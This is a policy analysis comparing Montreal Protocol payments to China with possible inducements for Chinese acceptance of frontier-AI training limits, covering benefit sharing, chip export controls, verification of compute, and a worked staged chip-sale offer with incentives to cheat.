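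The American contribution is also shrinking with the budget. At its maximum share of 22%, the United States would owe about $79 million of the new money for 2027–2029, compared with about $116 million for 2024–2026. Congress has to approve the money, so the United States may not pay the full amount.

Some of the criticism comes from developing countries. CEEW, an Indian research group, argued in 2015 that India shouldn't get the same treatment as China. Small countries also have an interest, because money for China's remaining HCFCs comes out of the same budget as theirs. At the July talks, Cuba and several Pacific island states said that the estimates should reflect the high fixed costs of running programmes in small countries.

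China has a strong legal case for keeping its Article 5 status, because the treaty has no rule that removes a country once it becomes richer. China also accepted limits on HFCs as an Article 5 country with the right to funding, so taking that right away would change the terms after China had committed to them.

China can also point to results. By its own figures, it made more than half of all developing countries' cuts with about 29% of the Fund's money. The Ozone Secretariat lists a request from China for equal treatment in any review of past costs. That request is also fair, because a country shouldn't be paid less than the standard rate others receive just because its cuts are cheap.

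The case is weaker on ability to pay. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, both much poorer than China, are on the list of contributors. China's quotas and product bans also show that it can regulate HFCs before receiving a grant for a national plan. But the limits so far have required little of its producers, so this doesn't prove that China would accept the deeper cuts after 2035 on the same basis.

Donors can block any grant, so they can keep offering China less money, as they did with HCFCs, without first settling whether it should remain an Article 5 country. China can respond by delaying its HFC plan, and neither side has much reason to compromise before 2035.

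## Proposals and official statements: what could be offered to China for AI limits

Donors to the ozone fund disagree over whether China is still poor enough to be paid. Researchers who design AI agreements have mostly avoided that dispute, because the benefits they propose would go to countries without leading AI companies. The main proposals could offer China access to chips, a share of control over the agreement, or limits on American companies, but none would create a fund to pay China for restraint.

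### Countries with and without frontier AI

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. It lists three kinds of things a country could share: the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

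Most of the givers would be "frontier AI states", whose companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 these were mainly the United States and China, so China would be expected to give rather than receive. But by the same paper's income definition, China was still a middle-income country, so it could claim to belong among both the givers and the recipients, much as it is both the largest producer of HFCs and an Article 5 country.

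A country without frontier AI would receive shared benefits in return for promising to follow safety rules and perhaps not to start a risky programme of its own. China, by contrast, would be paid to stop or slow work that its companies are already doing.

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways that sharing AI's benefits could reduce risk. Frontier states could make access to the benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement. They could also promise other countries a share of the gains, so that those countries would be less badly off if they lost the race and would have less reason to take risks to win it. But sharing the technology itself could increase risk, because a country too far behind to compete might then think it could win.

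They treat sharing with a rival as a special case. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer competitors restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. The United States did not have that kind of dominance in July 2026, when *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) put its lead over China at about seven months.

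### Money and a share of the gains

The simplest offer is cash. Dennis and colleagues suggest that governments could share part of AI companies' profits or the tax on them, give other countries equity in the companies, or set up a global AI development fund. They discuss these mainly as ways to help poorer countries. The only US government sum they cite is a $100 million pledge for AI training and access in developing countries, which is about 8% of the combined value of the Multilateral Fund's largest agreements with China.

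If a country accepted a limit in return for a promised share of future profits, it would have to act first, and the payer could later break its promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which had planned around such benefits could end up worse off if the giver withdrew them. The limit might also delay the most profitable systems, which would leave less to share.

Governments could instead pay the people who would lose their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, cites the International Science and Technology Center. The center was set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't help others build weapons.

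The number of people involved is fairly small. Papers on three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list 544 contributors in total. Paying each a hypothetical $1 million a year would cost $544 million annually. The total would in less than two and a half years exceed the $1.28 billion in the Fund's largest agreements with China. The draft doesn't specify a sum or who would pay it.

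### Chips and relief from export controls

Chips are the inducement that the United States and its allies control most directly. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement modelled loosely on the nuclear treaties. Members would regulate their most capable AI systems, share the benefits, and keep the necessary hardware from countries outside the agreement. The United States and its allies could withhold the hardware because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips.

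The countries that gain most from AI would have to contribute, mainly to benefit members in the Global South. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting the models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design the package from the start, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join this agreement, but notes that it would be much weaker without China if China succeeded in building its own chip industry. Joining would presumably give China access to hardware that export controls now restrict. The United States could offer that access without asking Congress for aid money, but it would be supplying the main input to the activity that the agreement limits.

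O'Keefe warns in general terms that a badly designed package could let a country leave the agreement and keep the chips or models it had received. Hardware that blocks certain uses even after export would be a partial remedy, though nobody yet knows how well it would resist a government determined to defeat it. Renting out computing capacity in a data centre abroad would be easier to reverse, because the owner could cut off the user.

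The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also recommended using chips as leverage, but over countries other than China. The Trump administration was then planning to replace Joe Biden's rule on chip exports, which had sorted countries into tiers. Carnegie advised keeping the tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more favourably, and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". For China, it recommended cracking down harder on smuggling.

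### Access to models and joint research

China lacks official access to the best-known American models. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world but not in China, according to Dennis and colleagues. Offering China access would cost the companies little and might earn them money. But access would be worth less to China, which has strong models of its own, than to a country without them.

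If the agreement later breaks down, a company can close an account on a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a system of conditional access. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection.

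Other proposals would share the research itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) describes a joint project that would develop advanced AI and distribute the benefits among its member states. Countries otherwise left out of the race would gain some influence over it. But the project would choose its staff partly through security checks, which could limit Chinese researchers' access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build systems and supply them to people the market serves badly. This is closer to development aid than to a bargain with China.

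Safety research may be easier to share with a rival, because some of it helps both sides without making either stronger. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the United States sharing tracking data with other governments, including China's, so that satellites don't collide. In AI, the equivalent might be warnings about accidents or methods for testing models. Sharing these would make a limit easier to comply with, but would hardly compensate China for giving up more capable systems.

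### American restraint as the inducement

The draft by Scher and colleagues includes no payment to China. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops work towards superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. China's main gain would be that the United States also stopped.

A country benefited from other countries' cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals whether or not it joined the Montreal Protocol. An AI agreement between two leading powers would be different. If the United States would accept a limit only when China did, American restraint would be a benefit of joining and could partly replace a side payment.

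The draft limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban would apply to models of a size that Chinese companies have already built. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the banned level and about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval.

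China would also gain formal power. It and the United States would be the first two members of an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus, so each would have a veto. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run in the middle range, wherever it took place. Chinese inspectors could therefore block an American company's training run, and vice versa. Council members would fund the organization, so China would be a contributor from the start.

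Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement. An equal limit on both countries would benefit China relative to the United States, because it would stop the leader from using its advantage to move further ahead. This may make the offer attractive to China, but it also gives the United States a reason to refuse.

The draft is also meant to avoid a dispute over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear treaty but says it follows the treaty's principles, and it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, so China wouldn't have to accept Taiwan as a signatory.

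Under the draft, China would help run the agreement, while other countries would get more conventional inducements to join, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries outside the agreement would not get that access, and the coalition could impose sanctions on those that resisted.

Finke's version is less demanding. The NATO countries and China would limit the computation used in training, under an agreement that sets out how the limit could later be raised. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for safe development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. These terms would make joining less risky for China, because it wouldn't be giving up advanced AI forever or trusting the other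 members to let it leave.

### What a violator would lose

The Multilateral Fund can withhold its next instalment if China misses a target. An agreement without payments needs a different penalty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one possibility, which resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Countries would need a certificate of compliance, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

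| Proposal | What members accept | What a violator risks |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Safety rules for the most capable systems | Expulsion and loss of advanced chips and software |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, attack |
| Finke | A limit on training computation | Mainly damage to its reputation |
| *The Open-Weight Paradox* | International oversight of AI | Closer monitoring, then suspension of its certificate and restricted use of shared infrastructure |
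| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Certification and trade rules | Restricted AI trade with certified countries if it loses its certificate |

The penalties in Scher and colleagues' draft look the most severe, but the Executive Council might be unable to impose them on either of its founders, China and the United States. Its decisions require consensus, as do surprise inspections of suspected sites, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

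The draft partly makes up for this by allowing any member with credible evidence of a violation to act alone before the council reviews the case. That member's options include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, in the extreme case, destroying facilities. The draft describes force as a last resort and would forbid retaliation against justified action. In practice, each power would be deterred mainly by what the other might do.

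Finke assumes the opposite extreme, in which neither side can stop the other's AI development and material penalties are minor. Reputation would then matter most, and its value would depend partly on whether countries still had much to gain from trade. Some researchers hope for a middle way in which each country holds a digital key to the other's AI hardware and can stop it from running by withholding the key.

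### The ozone treaty as a model

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, the availability of alternatives, and financial arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It suggests that similar arrangements could help countries or companies that AI safety measures put at a disadvantage. It also cautions that, compared with the ozone case, AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and affects competition more immediately.

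Finke surveys treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and several arms-control agreements, to see how they end. None lists conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly set out what happens if one country wants to leave. This omission matters more for AI limits, because most proposals treat them as temporary, whereas nobody expects to need CFCs again.

The legal scholars Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, are more critical of borrowing from older treaties. They argue that many proposals for AI institutions rest on light analogies and say little about how the treaty would work. Scher and colleagues similarly acknowledge, about their own draft, that past agreements show governments can accept a mechanism, but not that it would be effective for AI.

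Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, in which countries first agree on general duties and add detailed protocols later. They would include specific obligations from the start where countries already agree, to keep an AI convention from being too vague to matter. China could join such a convention before settling what it would accept or receive under a later protocol, as it did with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

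### What China has asked for

As it did in the ozone talks, China calls for wider access to technology in its public statements on AI, but it now also presents itself as a supplier. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative names "shared benefits" as one of three fundamental principles, according to Dennis and colleagues. It includes support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries and access to AI products and services.

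In the initiative, China also objects to technological monopolies and to unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, evidently referring to American export controls. In July 2025 China followed the initiative with a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organization.

These positions suggest that China might want relief from export controls, which would help its companies, and a leading role in sharing AI with poorer countries, which would bring it influence and customers. In 1989, by contrast, China and India asked richer countries to pay for the phase-out of CFCs in China and India. China's demand for open access to technology does not include an offer to accept limits in return, and the initiative's general principles do not set terms for such an exchange.

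### American policy and the talks in 2026

The United States has used its control of chips against China rather than as an inducement. Dennis and colleagues note that it has coordinated its restrictions with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because companies there supply essential parts of the chip industry. Any broad easing of the restrictions might therefore require several governments to act. They also point out that Washington and Beijing each treat leadership in AI as a national priority.

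The US and Chinese governments nevertheless held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, under their existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reports a briefing by China's commerce ministry. The same round covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Negotiators who discuss AI alongside trade could in principle exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, though the ministry didn't report any such exchange.

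Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. According to the two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

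The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the name does not limit the talks to AI far beyond human ability. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two leaders agreed on the name, but the Chinese government's text uses "AI".

Two days after the Chinese announcement, The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China welcomed the talks. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. This may have been the exchange planned for November.

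The AI passages in the September announcements commit the two countries to talk and to warn each other about incidents. These passages set no limit on AI development and offer China no money, chips or access to models.

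## Comparing the conditions: what carries over from ozone to AI

The September 2026 announcements did not specify what either government might offer the other in return for a limit on AI. The history of ozone payments is a useful guide to such an offer only where the conditions that made payment work for refrigerants also hold for AI.

### The cost of stopping

The Fund's largest agreements with China total $1.28 billion over 35 years, or about $37 million a year. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) projects that 13 Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026. That is about $381 million a day, so the 35-year total would cover less than three and a half days of this investment. The credit rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140–165 billion a year on capital investment in 2026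 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026).

A more generous count of the Fund's payments changes little. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) puts all contributions to the Fund at $5 billion by November 2023, with nearly $1 billion more budgeted for 2024–2026. Even if China had received all $6 billion, it would cover only 16 days. 李's *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (2026) reports that Tencent alone made capital investments of 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) between July and September 2026, more than nine times the value of the Fund's agreements with China.

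But investment is a poor measure of what a limit would cost. A company that stops building data centres saves the money, and the Fund's incremental-cost rule would subtract that saving. The company loses the profit it would have made. Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, reports Rhodium's estimate that all of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year. If a limit on the largest training runs cost companies a tenth of that revenue, full compensation would be about $1.1 billion a year. At that rate, payments would match the total value of the Fund's agreements with China every 14 months. The annual sum is large for an environmental fund, but it is only about 0.13% of the $800 billion that Rhodium expects to go into American data centres in 2026.

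Some companies might lose even less from a ban on the largest models. DeepSeek's founder says the company can't afford to train them, so it would lose little for now.

Current revenue understates the loss, though, because companies are investing 13 times as much as they earn from AI in the hope of much larger profits. A 10% annual return on the 2026 investment alone would be $13.9 billion. Rich countries could still afford that, at least for a few years. Neither estimate includes the economic growth or military strength that the Chinese government might expect from AI, so the government could reject a sum that would satisfy the companies.

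### Substitutes

China stayed out of the Copenhagen Amendment until 2003 partly because nobody could promise its farmers a workable replacement for methyl bromide. Under AI limits, the replacement would have to be either narrower systems, such as drug-design tools, or general models that stay below the limit.

Today's AI models might be good enough for many customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open ones, which anyone can download. The best open model scored three points below the best closed one and cost 60% as much. Mozilla found that either kind would do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. A business that uses AI for such tasks would lose little if its supplier's models stayed at today's level. Chinese companies could keep selling to it, much as CFC producers went on to sell HCFCs.

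The comparison is weaker for governments. A refrigerator without CFCs keeps food just as cold, but a drug-design model can't plan a military campaign or run a research laboratory, so the limit would remove the abilities that give a country an advantage over its rivals. A closer equivalent to a replacement chemical would be a system as capable as the banned one but reliably safe, which nobody yet knows how to build. Payers could fund research into it, but China would have to accept the limit before knowing whether the research would succeed.

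Replacements can also create new problems, as HFCs did. Developers can improve a model that is below the limit by using better training methods or by letting it compute for longer on each question. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs would therefore gradually allow more capable systems. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction could start another argument over compensation.

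### What would change hands

The Fund could give a factory CFC-free equipment without helping it to make CFCs, but a chip supplied to run existing AI models can also be used to train new ones.

It would take little hardware to break the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At half their top speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as the older H100, would reach that level in a little over two days. Rhodium reports that access to H200s appeared to be easing in 2026, with shipments to China from August. Even if inspectors kept every imported chip on permitted work, a company could move its ordinary business onto those chips and use its other chips for a banned run.

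Safety techniques are more like the equipment the Fund paid for, although some also make models more capable. Training on human feedback was partly meant to make models behave as people wanted, and it also made them far more useful. A government might also treat better safety methods as a reason to build more powerful systems sooner.

Safety techniques would be too small an incentive on their own, but they could accompany another offer, as training accompanied the Fund's grants.

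### Rivalry

Donors could pay for Chinese refrigerant factories without much concern for their own security, but American senators see AI chips as a security concern. At a December 2026 Senate Banking Committee hearing entitled "Protecting America's AI Advantage", the Republican chairman and the committee's senior Democrat both argued that chip sales had put national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

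People who fear losing control of AI reply that such a disaster would harm both countries, so an agreement that prevents it shouldn't be judged by who gains more. The earlier model of relative gains can test this reply. Suppose that under a joint limit the United States loses 10, because it gives up the benefits of its lead, and China gains 4. If the United States gives no weight to China's gain, it accepts the limit as long as the limit also reduces its expected loss from disaster by at least 10.

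With a weight of 0.5 on China's gain, the political cost to the United States rises to 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12. The disaster also counts for less, because preventing it spares the rival too. If avoiding it is worth $L$ to each country, the American net benefit is

$$L - 0.5L - 12$$

so $L$ must be at least 24. If the limit reduces the chance of disaster by two percentage points, the United States must value the disaster at 1,200 to accept. At a weight of 1, no shared danger is large enough, because the two countries' losses cancel out.

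That last result is implausible for a disaster that neither country survives, because there would be no later contest in which the rival's losses helped. If each government counts such a loss in full but still cares about relative gains otherwise, $L$ needs to be only 12. The reply is therefore strong for governments that believe loss of control is likely and would be extremely destructive.

The most important question is whether both governments believe that they share a danger from AI. The leading country may think its own developers are careful enough, or that finishing first is the best way to stay safe. By 1990 the members of the ozone treaty agreed on what was destroying ozone and had measurements to show it. There is no comparable measurement of the risk that people will lose control of AI. The planned US–Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents suggests that both governments see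 some shared danger, but it would require them to give up much less than a limit would.

### Exclusion and the worth of access

Chip export controls, like the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, deny outsiders something they want. Under the participation condition, such a penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining would remove it. The ozone treaty's members would trade with any country that joined, but the United States already restricts chip exports to China and has not said which AI limits would end the restrictions. For now, China faces them whatever it does about AI safety.

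The United States could turn that penalty into a reward by promising to lift some of the controls, and its chip companies would make money from the sales. But China might not believe the promise. Chip controls are a believable threat because they serve US interests, just as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions served the countries that imposed them. That same self-interest makes a promise to lift the controls less believable.

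American politics adds to the doubt. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, as saying at the hearing, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut." Stan reports that in November 2026 the US government also moved to stop Chinese companies from renting overseas data centres full of Nvidia hardware.

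Smuggling lowers the value of legal access to chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators also pressed for the number of chips diverted to China, one of the questions that McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) leaves open. Without that number, nobody can say how much of China's demand smugglers meet. Legal chips would still be worth more to a buyer, since they come with support and a company can order them in bulk.

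Another clue is the gap between the two countries' models, which Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured with an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading American model scored 368. The best public American model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The comparison covers only public models, and companies may have had stronger private ones. It also counts only Chinese models that anyone can download, so China's true gap could be smaller if it had a better closed model.

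The three-month gap between Chinese and American companies could mean that chip controls hardly matter, in which case lifting them would be a small reward. It could also mean that Chinese companies have stayed close with less than a fifth of the American investment and would catch up if they could buy chips freely. Access would then be worth a great deal to China, but the United States would have strong reasons not to sell it.

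Company spending suggests that access to chips does matter. Rhodium attributes a decline in Tencent's investment in 2025 to difficulty obtaining them. In the third quarter of 2026, as supplies improved, Tencent's capital investment was more than six times that of a year earlier. But Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that a shortage of finance would probably matter more in the long run than a shortage of chips.

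If the United States wants to trade access to American chips for limits on AI, its offer will probably be worth less to China the longer it waits. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia products to Chinese suppliers. According to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026), ByteDance had already given domestic chips a larger share of its budget, partly because the Chinese government urged companies to buy them.

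### Verification

Air samples collected outside China, without its permission, exposed the illegal CFC-11 production in China. A training run releases nothing that identifies it, so outsiders monitoring AI would have to track the equipment used for training.

In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed several methods that might work together. Satellites can find large data centres from their construction, power lines and cooling. Inspectors could compare the chips on a site with the makers' sales records. Devices attached to the chips, or to the cables between them, could record what kind of work the computers are doing. Inspectors could also repeat small samples of a training run to check what its operator reported. Whistleblowers might reveal what these checks miss. Of these methods, only satellites can work as the air stations do, without the cooperation of the country being watched.

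How well satellites would work depends on the limit. Suppose a country completes a training run in 30 days on H100s running at half their top speed, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

| Size of training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 770 | 1 megawatt |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 77,000 | 108 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 770,000 | 1,080 megawatts |

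A gigawatt site is as hard to hide as a large power station. A training run at 10²⁴ FLOP would fit in an ordinary industrial building, and one batch of smuggled chips could be enough for it. Satellites could therefore do much of the monitoring for a high limit, but a low limit needs inspectors and accurate chip records. Even under a high limit, a country could make a run harder to detect by using fewer chips for longer or spreading them over several sites.

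In the ozone case, the Chinese government found it easier to monitor 16 producers of carbon tetrachloride than thousands of foam makers. Advanced chips also come from very few factories, so regulators could track them from the point of manufacture. But some of those factories are now in China, and outsiders can't count their output without Chinese help. Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries over the internet, so counting the chips in China wouldn't cover all the computation available to them.

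China already accepts international inspection of some civilian nuclear sites, which suggests that it might admit inspectors to declared data centres. Undeclared data centres would be a harder problem, as undeclared production was with CFC-11. The Chinese government would have to want the checks to work, because provincial officials may protect a company that brings them investment and prestige.

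### Reversibility

In 2013 China agreed to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses, according to ACHR News. It is easy to check that a line has been dismantled, and rebuilding one is costly. An AI company that stops a training run still has its chips, staff and data, and could start again the same day. Payers could ask it to destroy hardware, but the chips that train models also run them, so the company would also lose business that the limits allow.

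No agreement could recall model weights that have already been released. CFC-11 that has already escaped can't be collected either, but unlike model weights, it slowly breaks down. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives five examples of developers that release weights for anyone to download and run, and four of them are Chinese. Moonshot, one of the four, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026.

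A limit could still be useful after models have been released, because governments could stop companies from training stronger ones, and customers who kept the existing models would have less reason to object. The CFC-11 case also shows that closing factories doesn't erase the knowledge of how to make a banned product. But every new release raises the level of capability below which a limit can't work, so an agreement that took five years to negotiate could restrain much less than one signed now. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

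Paying China by selling it chips or sharing model weights would give it a lasting gain in return for restraint that it could end at once.

### A worked offer

Suppose the United States and China agree that for three years neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times what DeepSeek-R1 required. In return, the United States allows Chinese companies to rent and then buy advanced chips, in stages. The numbers are hypothetical.

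Each sale would cover 50,000 chips. At the 2025 price of H100s, they would cost the Chinese buyers about $1.6 billion, more than all the Fund's largest agreements with China. Running at half speed, these chips could exceed the limit in about 46 days. The United States would therefore spread out the sales and check compliance between them, as the Fund does with its instalments.

| Step | Exchange | How China could cheat or withdraw | How the United States could cheat or withdraw |
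|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both declare their large data centres and chips | Omit a site that uses smuggled chips | Use the Chinese list to find smugglers, then abandon the deal |
| Month 6 | After inspections in both countries, Chinese companies may rent 50,000 chips abroad | Move ordinary work onto rented chips and use its own for a banned run | End the rentals once it knows what China has |
| Month 12 | First sale of 50,000 chips, for monitored sites in China | Move the chips, or keep them and expel the inspectors | Refuse export licences after China has complied for a year |
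| Months 18, 24 and 30 | Another 50,000 chips each time, if checks find no violation | Start a banned run when few sales remain | Delay the sales or supply weaker chips |
| Month 36 | Renew the agreement or let it end | Leave with 200,000 chips | Leave with its lead intact |

China has more reason to cheat as fewer sales remain. Suppose each sale is worth 2 to China and a secret run above the limit is worth 5. After the first sale, three remain, worth 6. If China expects the inspectors to catch any violation, it complies, because cheating would gain 5 and lose 6. After the second sale, the remaining two are worth only 4, so it cheats.

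Weaker checks make cheating worthwhile sooner. If inspectors have only an even chance of catching a violation, the expected loss after the first sale is 3, and cheating is worthwhile immediately. Larger sales would increase what China stood to lose, but would also give it more chips.

A better remedy is to give China a benefit that continues only while it complies. The rentals could do this, because the owner can end them at any time. If they were worth 2 to China every six months, and inspectors had an even chance of catching a violation, China would have reason to comply as long as it expected at least three more years of access. If better Chinese chips halved the value of renting, China would need to expect at least five and a half more years. The United States would also have to reverse its recent move against overseas rentals and then persuade China that a later administration wouldn't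 restore it.

An AI agreement could borrow one more term from the Fund's agreements. When China accepted the Multilateral Fund's money for cutting HCFC consumption, it gave up the right to seek more for the same cuts. A similar clause would stop China from demanding extra chips for the same limit halfway through the agreement. It wouldn't stop China from asking for more in return for renewal, when it would have more computing power and less need of American supplies.

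China would also need protection against American cheating. The United States could train a banned model at a hidden site, and China couldn't punish it by withholding chips. China's most direct response would be to resume its own training, which would end the limit. Chinese inspectors would therefore need the same access to American data centres that American inspectors had in China, and Congress might find that harder to accept than the chip sales.

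Withdrawal at the end is the hardest step to make safe. With 200,000 purchased chips, China could complete a training run at the limit in about 12 days. Requiring four months' notice before withdrawal would help the United States only if inspectors stayed in the data centres until the notice expired.
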